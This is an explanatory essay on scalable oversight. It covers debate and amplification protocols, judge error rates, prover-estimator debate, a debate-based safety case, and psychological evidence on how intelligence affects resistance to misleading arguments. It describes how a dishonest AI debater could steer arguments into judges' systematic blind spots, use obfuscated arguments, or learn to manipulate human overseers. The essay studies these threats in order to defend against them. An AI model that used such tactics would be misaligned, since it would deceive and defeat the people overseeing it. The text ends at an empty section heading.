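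A panel doesn't have to decide by simple majority. According to *When consensus acquits*, a paper on jury verdicts, the best rule under Condorcet's assumptions is to require a threshold number of votes. The Mishnah, an early code of rabbinic law, required a majority of one to acquit but a majority of two to convict, because the two errors are not equally bad. A developer who cares most about not rewarding wrong answers could require unanimous approval. Three independent judges who are each 80% accurate would then approve a wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, but they would approve a right one only 51% of the time. Requiring unanimity would not correct an error that all the judges share.

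Theorists in the 1990s asked whether jurors who think about each other's votes would still vote on their own evidence. If conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote affects the verdict only when all the others have voted to convict, which gives the juror a reason to doubt their own impression. Paying judges for their own accuracy rather than the panel's should remove this incentive to vote against their own evidence.

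Discussion can also make judges less independent. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. In panels of seven copies, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and characters, where the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

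Mixing models did not help in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges. The best panel of three different models scored 84.5%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone, because weaker members persuaded the stronger one to abandon correct verdicts. Even among three copies of the strongest model, a correct copy switched to a wrong verdict in 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies initially disagreed. Collecting votes before the judges talk is therefore safer.

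Random slips are the easiest errors to fix. A more able judge would make fewer of them, but adding a few judges of the same ability would also reduce them.

### Errors a debater can aim for

The table assumes that a blind spot covers a fixed share of questions. That share may change during training, because the AI influences which questions reach the judge.

Suppose Alice keeps splitting a disputed claim in a recursive debate that could end at any of 1,000 small questions, ten of which the judge would get wrong. If the debate ended at a random question, the judge would err 1% of the time. But Alice chooses how to split the claim, so if it is false, she may be able to place the falsehood in one of those ten questions. The judge would then rule for Alice even if Bob challenged the right subclaim.

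Alice needs only one question that the judge gets wrong, so she can still win against a better judge who gets five of the questions wrong. The improvement does help if the remaining errors are so rare that she never finds them in training, or if her claim can't be split in a way that leads to one of them. But halving a judge's error rate need not halve the number of debates that a dishonest debater wins.

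According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries could reduce the risk. The argument that dishonest debaters could win assumes that the judge's errors are predictable and that a debater can steer the dispute towards them. The relevant measure is therefore the judge's accuracy on the worst claims a debater can reach, not its average accuracy. Experiments that assign debaters a fixed statement to defend measure only the average, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

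Similar arithmetic supports using a diverse jury. Suppose again that three judges are each right 80% of the time and that half of each judge's errors come from a blind spot, but each judge has a different blind spot. The majority is then right about 91% of the time. If an AI steers every debate into one judge's blind spot, the panel is still right when both of the other judges are, which happens 79% of the time. If all three judges share the blind spot, the panel is never right on those questions.

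A panel of three stronger judges who are each right 90% of the time, but always make the same mistakes, would be right 90% of the time, slightly less often than the weaker, more varied panel. It would have no protection against an AI that found those mistakes. A varied panel is less protected if the AI can find an argument that fools two judges at once, and some errors may be common to nearly everyone.

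There is still little evidence for diverse juries. Carro and colleagues found that when most of the AI judges held the same false belief, voting did not correct the error, as Voudouris and colleagues predict for uniform panels. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting by mixed panels, which is closest to the proposal, and they didn't let the debaters search for the panel's weaknesses.

Judges' mistakes tend to be approvals of wrong solutions rather than rejections of right ones. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, wrong approvals made up at least 70% of the mistakes in 14 of 20 combinations of model pairing and protocol, and all of the mistakes in debates on one set of 120 logic puzzles. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, split its mistakes more evenly. Proposers trained on the stronger judges' verdicts would therefore have an incentive to produce wrong solutions that look right.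 This alone doesn't prove that an AI could predict which wrong solutions would pass, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that AI judges do get fooled under reinforcement learning.

### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, after they came up in experiments on debate. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones, and the honest debater knows the argument contains a flaw but can't find it.

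Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find the two factors in a reasonable time. Alice splits her claim into 1,000 subclaims, each stating that no number in a certain range divides the big number. Together the ranges cover every possible value of the smaller factor, so exactly one subclaim is false. If the rules require Bob to name it, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right. If he does, Alice splits that range into 1,000 more and he has to guess again, and so on for about 100 rounds.

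The judge has made no error here. A more able judge would help only by deciding the disputed subclaim directly, which neither AI can do. A judge could realistically do this in milder cases, as in the protocol by Li and colleagues, where a judge who can settle larger subclaims ends the debate sooner. A judge could also learn to distrust arguments that rest on 1,000 separate claims, but would then distrust honest arguments with the same structure too.

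Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. For software, she has to document how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the efficiency of a recursive debate.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and four colleagues, offers a remedy that keeps the recursion. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can locate an error in the probabilities, Bob wins.

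In the example, Bob can give every range a 99.9% probability of containing no factor. The 1,000 small doubts add up to one expected false subclaim, which matches the result of the fast test. To win, Alice would have to find a range where 99.9% is badly wrong, which means finding the factor, the same difficult task that protected her before.

Bob can provably always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. The proof builds Bob's strategy by playing Alice against herself many times, so Alice's strategy must be fixed first. It guarantees that an honest Bob wins on average, not in every debate.

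This can also make an honest Alice lose. Suppose the number is prime and she argues for it with the same 1,000 ranges. All her subclaims are true, but Bob can again give each of them 99.9%. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for Alice to show that he is wrong, so she loses with a true claim. The researchers therefore require stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much.

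Their example of a stable argument is a programmer's case for a large software change, supported by many reliable tests. Bob may doubt any single test, but together the tests still make it likely that the program works. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true claim, and training should push her to find it. If none exists, she loses even though she is right, but the protocol's guarantee against accepting false answers does not depend on stability.

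A stronger judge can't make an unstable argument stable, but might judge the claim without breaking it into such small parts. In ordinary cases, the protocol should leave the judge little to do. For example, debaters in a dispute about software might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library is running, which anyone who knows where to look can check.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability through conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given others, which made the main proof wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it in a July 2026 revision by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

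Experiments also lag behind the theory. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that the 2024 studies by Khan et al. and Kenton et al. used protocols similar to the original debate protocol, without probabilities on subclaims. It lists testing the newer protocols as an open problem.

### Good human input in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote an outline of one at UK AISI. They imagine an AI company using an AI agent for internal research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. Their argument has four parts:

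- Training has brought the debaters close to their best play.
- At best play, the system is rarely wrong.
- Continued training keeps it that way during use.
- The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster, because the agent works in an isolated data centre that the company resets regularly.

Human judgement enters in the second part. UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible line of argument and asks a human, or a model simulating one, to decide at the end of each. That process is too large to run, but debate should reach the same answers by following a single line. If the human answers are systematically wrong, even a perfect debate will reproduce the errors. The sketch therefore assumes "good human input", meaning that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions people are asked.

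Random errors should average out over training, so this assumption comes down to two limits on systematic error. People's answers must not be too far from the truth, and the simulating model's predictions must not differ too much from those answers. A more able judge helps only with the first, and makes little difference if the model learns the judge's verdicts badly or deliberately misrepresents them.

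UK AISI suggests testing human judges on questions with known answers, as in mathematics, but notes that accuracy there may not carry over to other subjects, that some human biases are still unknown, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable. The researchers expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. To reduce bias, they leave questions of value out of the agent's work, but they still expect reasoning failures, which are the errors a more able judge is most likely to avoid.

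Better judges can't catch an inconsistency if no single judge sees all of it. Suppose Alice argues that a drug is safe, using "safe" to mean "causes no deaths" in one subclaim and "causes no side effects" in another. Each judge sees only one small question and may answer it correctly even though the whole argument is invalid. Cross-examination can expose the switch because Alice has to keep her answers consistent. Prover-estimator debate doesn't currently expose it, and UK AISI hopes that later protocols will combine it with cross-examination.

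The sketch would also let a research paper out of the data centre only if it passes several debates in a row. This guards against random errors, but a paper that exploits a systematic error would pass every time.

### Overruling the judge, or giving no verdict

A protocol can also allow for human errors without knowing where they are. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule that assumes people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions. Bob, the debater trying to refute Alice, can mark up to that share as unreliable and replace the human answers with his own. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument survives any such set of errors. A frozen copy of Bob decides which questions to mark, to keep him from changing his choices as the debate goes on.

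If human judges are wrong on 1% of questions instead of 5%, the developer can let Bob overrule them less, and more true arguments succeed.

The difficulty is choosing which set of questions *ε* is a share of. If it is a share of all the questions people normally get, Bob could mark every question that bears on Alice's claim, since these would be a tiny fraction. A commenter on the post raised a version of this objection. Alice could also steer the debate towards odd questions that people usually get wrong, without raising their overall error rate by much. If *ε* is instead a share of the questions that debates produce, someone has to find out how often people get those wrong, and nobody knows the answers to many of them.

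One reply under the post suggests comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. Stronger judges would then be useful for measuring other judges' errors, even if they are too expensive to judge every debate. Alternatively, the reply suggests raising *ε* until the AI can no longer do useful work and then lowering it slightly, though it admits this "isn't amazing".

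Irving suggests a more cautious approach in which the protocol reports uncertainty when a debate leads to questions too different from those people usually get right. His analogy is Newtonian physics. Physicists knew the range of speeds and sizes over which they had tested Newton's laws, and they saw signs of trouble before relativity and quantum theory replaced those laws. A judge who can't assess a new theory may still recognise that an argument applies an old one outside its tested range.

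The drawback is a limit on which answers people can use. The AIs may have the answer when the protocol gives only uncertainty, and Irving accepts that this would be fatal if success depended on that answer, for instance in a competition between AIs. More able judges would raise the limit because they would be reliable on more questions. But the protocol would still need a way to identify where their reliability ends. This is hardest in subjects such as philosophy, where nobody has tested the limits of human judgement the way physicists tested the limits of Newton's laws.

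## How capable must the human at the base of amplification be?

A debate judge settles one small point at the end of an argument. In amplification, the person also decides how to divide the question and combine the replies, so their ability could matter much more, depending on what many copies of the same person can work out together.

### From one person to a tree of copies

Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, defined its ideal form, HCH, by imagining a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would with the machine's help. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies.

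Suppose Hugh has to choose between two designs for a city's public transport, an example from Christiano and colleagues. He asks copies of himself which design would be more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. The copy that gets the cost question asks other copies about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. At the bottom of the tree, the questions are small enough for a copy to answer alone, such as what a comparable project cost. The answers pass back up until Hugh has three to weigh. He then has to decide how much extra money a faster journey is worth, so the result reflects his values as well as his reasoning.

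If every copy asked ten questions, the sixth level below Hugh would contain a million copies. Iterated distillation and amplification, the training loop from 2018, approximates the tree without running all of it. In the distillation step, the model learns to answer directly, without the person or the smaller questions. Each round of the loop adds roughly one level to the tree.

In one of the 2018 toy problems, the model had to say where one of 64 items ends up after up to 63 rounds of the same shuffle. For 20 shuffles, the algorithm standing in for the human asked where the item would be after 10, and then where an item starting from that position would be after 10 more. The model first learned two and three shuffles, which it could do without help from copies of itself. With those answers it could learn four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on. Accuracy fell slightly at each level,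 because each answer depended on several from the level below.

The process needed few decisions from the algorithm that stood in for the human. A second model learned to predict how the algorithm split questions and combined answers, then produced most of the training data. Across the five problems, the developers consulted the algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more decisions. Even so, if the ratio stays close to this, a developer could use only its most able people.

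The human also does less of the work as training goes on. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, explains that the trusted assistants do most of the checking of each new model. They question it at random about why it acted as it did, and the developer penalises it heavily if the answers reveal an attempt to deceive. The person's ability therefore matters most in the early rounds, when they have little help. A failure in one round can spoil all the later ones, as in the chains of nested oversight that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models.

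In the version of amplification where an AI predicts what the human, Hugh, would say, Christiano notes that the result can't be more capable than the AI doing the predicting, however capable Hugh is. A more able person is probably harder to predict, so at some point a better human would add nothing until the learning algorithm improved too.

### The universality threshold

Suppose a clerk can add two digits and pass a carried 1 to the next clerk. A team of such clerks can add numbers of any length. Clerks who can't handle the carry will get most long sums wrong, however many there are. A clerk who can add three digits at a time finishes a 300-digit sum in 100 steps instead of 300, but can't do any sum that the first team couldn't.

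The universality threshold is a proposed level of ability above which a large enough tree of copies could answer any question that its members could ever learn to answer. Below that level, some questions would stay out of reach however large the tree. Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction, meaning a line between two groups of agents such that no team from the lower group can match any agent in the upper one.

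In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that the success of both amplification and debate at scale depends on whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some effective kinds of reasoning are beyond human understanding.

If people are above the threshold, a smarter human reaches the same answers with fewer levels and fewer mistakes. This would still be valuable because a safe method also has to keep up with developers who don't use it. Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make such a method useless. The saving would come mainly in training, because the finished model answers directly without running the tree.

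If people are just below the threshold, a small improvement in their ability could matter more than any increase in the number of copies. A developer might not notice in time that they are below it, because the tree would still do well on every question it can handle.

An amplification tree can fall short in two ways. The questions may be beyond what the person could work out even with unlimited time, and Christiano agrees that amplification can't exceed that limit. Or the person could work out the answer alone, but a team of copies can't because the work doesn't divide. Raising the person's ability addresses the first problem directly, but it helps with the second only if a more able person needs to divide the work less or is better at dividing it.

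### Arguments that people are above it, and below it

People learn subjects that their ancestors never needed, such as number theory and quantum physics, with much the same brains. Writing lets them work on problems that no one could hold in mind at once, and a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation that a computer can. But someone could follow an AI program's instructions on paper without understanding anything the program does, and the answers would then come from the program, not from the person's judgement. Oversight therefore requires the person to meet a threshold for understanding, which is much more demanding than being able to follow rules.

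Firms and research institutes do things that none of their members could do alone, which is some evidence that understanding can also be divided. Christiano and colleagues think that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another if a task doesn't divide into parallel parts, and they have no careers or office politics to worry about. The team also doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the developer can train on their answers and repeat the process.

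This argument shows how the first few rounds could work, but not that the gains continue. A team of ten might outperform one person by 10%, and a team of a million might outperform that person by 15%, with no further gain from adding people.

Skills that people can use but can't explain are a problem for amplification. The researcher Wei Dai gave the example of translation. A fluent translator has learned from thousands of sentences how French corresponds to English, but can't consult that knowledge except by translating. If the tree splits a sentence so that no copy sees all of it, the translation gets worse. Christiano accepts this, and expects that after enough splitting the system will no longer know any French and will only be able to recommend using a dictionary.

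Christiano thinks this could be acceptable if the system learns to use outside help well, including human translators. Explicit steps may also be able to replace some skills that people normally use without thinking. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what a picture showed and the judge could look at only one pixel. One debater might say the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then defend the claim about the ears by describing two edges that meet at about 60 degrees. Christiano believes the honest debater can win this game quite easily, which suggests that a tree could classify pictures too, though three informal rounds are little evidence.

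Large scientific leaps are harder to break into a tree of smaller questions. If twenty good physicists had divided the open problems of 1905 among themselves, they might have made progress on each without arriving at relativity, which required someone to give up an assumption that all the problems shared. None of them would have had a reason to give that assumption to a colleague as a separate question.

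### Workers who live for a day

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this kind of doubt into a specific test. Each copy in Christiano's scheme works for at most a day, because a developer couldn't collect enough examples of people thinking for a month. Yudkowsky imagines copies of someone who knows only arithmetic but could learn algebra in a day. He asks how any number of them, working in sequence, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without calculating it in full. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough to use in an engineering design. Second derivatives are easier to explain because acceleration is a familiar example.

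He also understood that the starting agents might be less able than an average person. He doubted that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day "ever gets to the point of inventing fire or the wheel". He was more optimistic about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, so for him both a person's ability and how long they live matter.

Yudkowsky's other objection is that good people who operate a system they don't understand can't make sure that it does good. He compares the tree to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The room as a whole gives good Chinese answers, but the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Similarly, if the tree invents Hessian-free optimisation and none of the copies understands calculus, none of them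 can tell whether the system is using it for good or harm.

Christiano, replying in the same document, thinks that even people with only a short time will "eventually converge to good enough answers" to the questions we face. On control, he answers that he doesn't expect a system to be safe merely because its parts are. In his view, systems become dangerous when something in them optimises for the wrong goal, and he hopes to build weak agents without such optimisation and then combine them without adding any. He agrees that well-meaning copies could still accidentally set up a harmful optimiser, and that the scheme would then have failed. He describes the disagreement as one about whether cognitive work can be divided, which experiments could settle.

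Yudkowsky's example is strongest for concepts that take longer to learn than a copy has. Copies can pass answers and notes to one another, but a single copy has to learn the skill itself. If learning calculus takes 100 hours, a copy with an eight-hour day would have to learn more than twelve times faster than normal, while a copy with three working weeks could learn it at normal speed. More time therefore helps as much here as a very large increase in intelligence, although it makes each training example more expensive.

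Choosing a mathematician as the base human is even easier, since every copy then starts the day with years of training. This solves the problem for calculus and any other concept that some living person has learned. A superhuman AI might rely on concepts nobody has learned, and for those only more time or a faster learner would help.

### Experiments with people who each see one part

Ought, a research non-profit, studied the question Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed on. It used the term "factored cognition" for dividing a thinking task into small pieces that people complete without seeing the whole.

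In an experiment published in 2020, Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. This exposed some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

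Understanding a film review takes no special knowledge, so the experiment mostly shows how hard it is to work with little context and gives little evidence of how capable the participants need to be. The disagreements are still a bad sign for larger trees, which have many more steps for people to get wrong.

### One mistake among 121 answers

Suppose Hugh's tree has three questions under each copy, as in the transport example, and four levels below Hugh. It then contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people, counting Hugh. If each makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^121, or about 30%.

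A more careful person who makes half as many mistakes raises the chance of a tree without mistakes to about 55%. Alternatively, three copies of the original person could answer each question and take the majority answer. The majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, which raises the chance to about 96%. If the three copies at each point use the same replies from below, this takes 363 answers instead of 121.

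| Levels below Hugh | People in the tree | 1% error rate | 0.5% error rate | Majority of three, each with a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 55% | 96% |
| 5 | 364 | 3% | 16% | 90% |
| 6 | 1,093 | 0.002% | 0.4% | 72% |

Halving the error rate isn't enough to make up for adding one more level. The careful person has a 16% chance of an error-free tree with five levels, compared with 30% for the ordinary person with four. Adding copies to each vote helps much more. With five copies instead of three, the six-level tree would be error-free about 99% of the time.

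These figures make the tree look more fragile than it would be in practice, since many mistakes wouldn't change the final answer. A copy who learns that a new railway will cost £40 would presumably ask again. But a tree can also go wrong when nobody makes an obvious mistake. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes agents whose goal is to increase YouTube's revenue. One group sensibly proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know why anyone wants more views, does this by counting every view three times. Voting at each point wouldn't help, because the first group left out the purpose when it passed on the task. A person better at splitting questions would have included it.

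### Why copies of one person make the same mistakes

The table's last column assumes that the three copies make their mistakes independently. Three different people might come close to this, but copies of Hugh share his memories, beliefs and habits of thought. If he has misremembered how railway costs are calculated, all three will get the calculation wrong. A model trained to predict Hugh may add its own mistakes, which the copies would also share. If the model always gives its most likely answer, asking it the same question three times will produce the same answer each time.

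Suppose that half of each copy's 1% error rate comes from mistakes that all the copies share. Voting removes almost all the other mistakes, but the four-level tree is free of mistakes only about 54% of the time, instead of 96%. This is no better than using one careful person at each point without voting.

Voting and a better human work well together here. If Hugh made half as many mistakes of both kinds and the copies still voted, the figure would rise from 54% to about 74%. Using copies of several people, as with the diverse juries proposed for debate, would also reduce the mistakes that the copies share.

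Christiano treats occasional mistakes and consistent ones as separate problems. Reliability amplification combines agents who are right some of the time into a group that is right almost always. But some inputs, which Christiano calls attacks, mislead the same person every time. If a clever argument persuades the human to sabotage the project, it will also persuade every copy of him. Christiano's proposed defence, security amplification, limits how much each copy sees.

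### How much each copy should see

William Saunders pointed out that people who discussed Christiano's proposal often had different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer has 15 minutes to a day and can read as much of the question and replies as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a fixed and fairly small set, and larger pieces of information pass from copy to copy without anyone reading them in full.

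Christiano reasons that a complicated attack may fail when it is split into pieces. If each copy sees only a small piece, and every possible piece is too simple to mislead a person, the group should be harder to attack than any of its members. He felt fairly safe with about 10^8 possible messages and unsafe with 10^30. Saunders calculated that this range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a simple grey picture.

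With so few possible messages, a developer could write down in advance what the person would reply to each one, then replace the person with that list without limiting what the tree can do. Intelligence at the moment of answering then matters very little, much as in the complexity results where the judge checks one logic gate.

The ability has to come earlier, from whoever works out how to divide hard problems into ten-word pieces. Saunders describes this as people finding out how to reason explicitly and the AI learning from that reasoning. The AI no longer learns to reason by watching people, and it loses the common sense that people apply when they see a whole problem. Realising this made Saunders more nervous about the proposal, because the designers have to solve in advance difficult philosophical problems that a capable person with a wide view could handle case by case.

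One difficulty for the human is splitting a question without creating a dangerous goal. Even a harmless-looking split can create one, such as asking one copy "What are the user's values?" and another "Which action is best according to those values?" If the first answer is slightly wrong, the second copy searches for the action that best serves the wrong values. Christiano concludes that the human needs more than good sense to avoid this. He thinks an existing person might manage if they were paranoid enough, but he mainly expects the solution to come from a better theory of how such optimisation arises.

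High-bandwidth overseers keep more of their skills, and could translate a whole paragraph or notice that a plan feels wrong. They are also easier to mislead, and one misled copy could pass a persuasive argument to the others. Yudkowsky writes that people "are not secure systems". He expects that a much smarter AI trained to win the approval of people with an IQ of 90 would learn to manipulate them.

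People can also talk themselves into false conclusions when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* suggests that some humans may have passed a rationality threshold, above which long reflection without an adversary leads only to correct beliefs. This differs from the universality threshold, because someone could be able to understand any argument and still settle on a wrong one.

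If a more capable person is also harder to mislead, the developer could let each copy read longer messages, and the tree would keep more of that person's unexplained skills. But it is difficult to test whether the person can be misled. Christiano estimated that ten people reading one message every 30 seconds could check about 2 million in a year. He suspected that choosing likely attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. At the top of that range, ten people could cover the equivalent of 2 billion random messages a year, which is enough if there are 10^8 possible messages. Messages of 20 words would allow roughly 10^16 possibilities, which the same team would need about 5 million years to cover.

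## Does higher intelligence protect people from misleading arguments?

Yudkowsky expected a much smarter AI to learn to manipulate people with an IQ of 90. Would people with an IQ of 130 be much safer? Psychologists have studied versions of this question since the 1960s, first with speeches and essays and later with news headlines and chatbots. They have found that people who reason well are better at telling true claims from false ones, but that several biases are about as strong in clever people as in everyone else.

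### Understanding a message and yielding to it

In the late 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a message has to get through two steps before it changes someone's mind. The person has to take it in, by paying attention and understanding it, and then has to yield to it. The chance of persuasion is roughly the product of the two:

P(persuaded) = P(takes it in) × P(yields after taking it in)

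A more able person is more likely to follow a hard argument and so be persuaded by it, but also more likely to spot a gap in it or remember a fact that contradicts it. The net effect depends on how hard the argument is, as these made-up figures illustrate.

| Message | Less able person | Average person | More able person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slogan | 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% | 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% | 1.00 × 0.20 = 20% |
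| Technical argument | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% | 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% |
| Very subtle argument | 0.02 × 0.60 = 1% | 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% | 0.40 × 0.20 = 8% |

If the model is right, a more intelligent judge is harder to persuade with slogans and other crude arguments, but easier to persuade with subtle arguments that few other people can follow.

In a 1992 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that people with higher intelligence were, on average, harder to influence than people with lower intelligence. People with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence, which is the hump that McGuire's model allows. The result for intelligence looks like the first row of the table, as we would expect if nearly all the participants could follow the messages. That result is weak evidence about arguments that only a few people can follow.

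A useful judge yields to correct arguments more often than to misleading ones. A judge who never changes their mind can't be misled, but also learns nothing from a debate, because correct arguments have to get through the same two steps as misleading ones. Experiments that only measure how far opinions move don't measure this ability, so studies that ask people to sort true claims from false ones are more relevant.

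### Telling true news from false

The largest body of such evidence uses news headlines. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. People averaged 68% accuracy, whereas guessing would give about 50%, since almost all the experiments used equal numbers of true and false headlines.

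Sultan and colleagues wanted to separate two things that accuracy combines. Discrimination ability is how much more believable true headlines seem to a person than false ones. Response bias is the person's general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Someone who calls every headline false gets all the false ones right without any ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

They measured analytical thinking with the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

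The table gives the estimated effects of four factors. A positive number in the last column means people answered "true" more often, and "unclear" means the 95% interval included zero.

| Factor | Effect on discrimination ability | Effect on answering "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Formal education | 0.07 (unclear) | 0.10 |
| Headline suits the person's politics | 0.10 (unclear) | 0.29 |
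| Headline seems familiar (six experiments) | 0.16 (unclear) | 1.03 |

Analytical thinking affected people's ability to tell true claims from false ones more than any other factor in the main analysis, including age and political identity. This is the best evidence that some kind of mental ability protects people from false claims. Education made little or no difference to how well people told true claims from false ones, and more educated people were slightly more inclined to believe whatever they read. If the same holds for debates, a developer would do better to choose judges by a short reasoning test than by their degrees.

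It isn't clear, though, which ability the test measures. Sultan and colleagues point out that high scorers may put in more effort, be better at overriding a first impression, or remember more useful facts, such as which sources are reliable. The first two are closer to habits than to intelligence, and people could perhaps learn them.

Familiarity had by far the largest effect on what people believed. People were more likely to believe headlines they thought they had seen before, whether or not the headlines were true. Sultan and colleagues note that earlier work found this effect at different levels of cognitive ability. A debater could try to exploit it by repeating a claim, and a more intelligent judge might not resist this any better than other people.

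Judging a headline is also much easier than judging a debate. Nobody wrote the headlines to fool a particular reader, nobody argued for them, and a person who knew the news could recognise some of the true ones.

### Bias towards one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to look for and judge evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, review experiments in which the strength of this bias had little or no relation to intelligence.

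In one group of experiments, people criticised flawed studies, some of which supported their opinions and some of which contradicted them. People with higher verbal ability gave better criticisms of both kinds, but they were just as likely as others to be harsher on the studies they disagreed with. In other research, more intelligent people thought of more arguments about an issue, but not many more against their own position.

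Stanovich and West tested the bias without asking participants for opinions about themselves or their politics. One group read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and that the United States was considering banning it. Another group read that Germany was considering banning the Ford Explorer, an American car, for the same reason. Both versions gave the same figure, which was the real one for the Ford.

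Of the people asked about a German car, 78.4% wanted to ban it in the United States, while 51.4% of those asked about an American car wanted Germany to ban it. The gap was as large among people above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, intelligence also has little to do with how strongly other biases such as framing (the way a choice is worded) and anchoring (the pull of a number they have just seen) affect people, if each person sees only one version of the problem.

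Intelligence does help in a different kind of task, judging whether an argument is logically valid. For example, this argument is valid, although its first premise is absurd: everything people smoke is good for their health, people smoke cigarettes, so cigarettes are good for people's health. In experiments with such arguments, people with higher ability are less distracted by whether the conclusion is true. Stanovich and colleagues think intelligence helps here because the instructions tell people to assume that the premises are true and to ignore what they know, whereas the car problem has no such instructions.

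On this account, intelligence makes people better able to set a belief aside, but doesn't make them notice when they need to. A debate protocol can remind them. If it explicitly tells judges to ignore their own opinions, and an opposing debater points out when they fail to, their task is more like the logic problem. More able judges may then do better, though Stanovich and colleagues were not studying debates. Courts are one of the few places where people already get such instructions.

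### Does being good with numbers make it worse?

A stronger claim is that ability can increase bias, because clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this by showing about 1,100 Americans a small table of results. Some saw results for a skin cream, while others saw the same kind of numbers for a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

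By design, a quick look at the table gives the wrong answer. Suppose 200 patients got better with the cream and 100 got worse, while 90 got better without it and 30 got worse. More people improved with the cream, but 67% of those who used it improved, compared with 75% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to do harm.

Participants who were good with numbers were more often right about the skin cream. On guns, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were bad with them. Kahan called this motivated numeracy. The proposed explanation is that people accept the quick answer if they like it, and do the harder calculation only if they don't.

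Later research has made this result look weaker. Sultan and colleagues call the idea heavily contested and cite several challenges to it, including studies with large, representative samples that failed to replicate it. Their own analysis did find a similar effect, in which people leaned towards headlines that suited their politics and analytical thinkers leaned more (an interaction of 0.16). They describe this effect as robust but small and recommend treating it with caution. Studies may disagree partly because they use different measures of ability, such as numeracy, education or intelligence.

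Even if the effect is real, it probably doesn't outweigh the benefits of reasoning well. In the headline data, analytical thinking comes with an extra lean of 0.16 towards one's own side, but also with a slightly larger general caution (−0.19) and a better ability to tell true headlines from false ones. A more analytical reader is therefore probably still less likely to believe a false headline that favours their own side. The safest conclusion is that ability doesn't reduce this bias much, and the evidence that it makes the bias worse is weak.

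### Experts and irrelevant details

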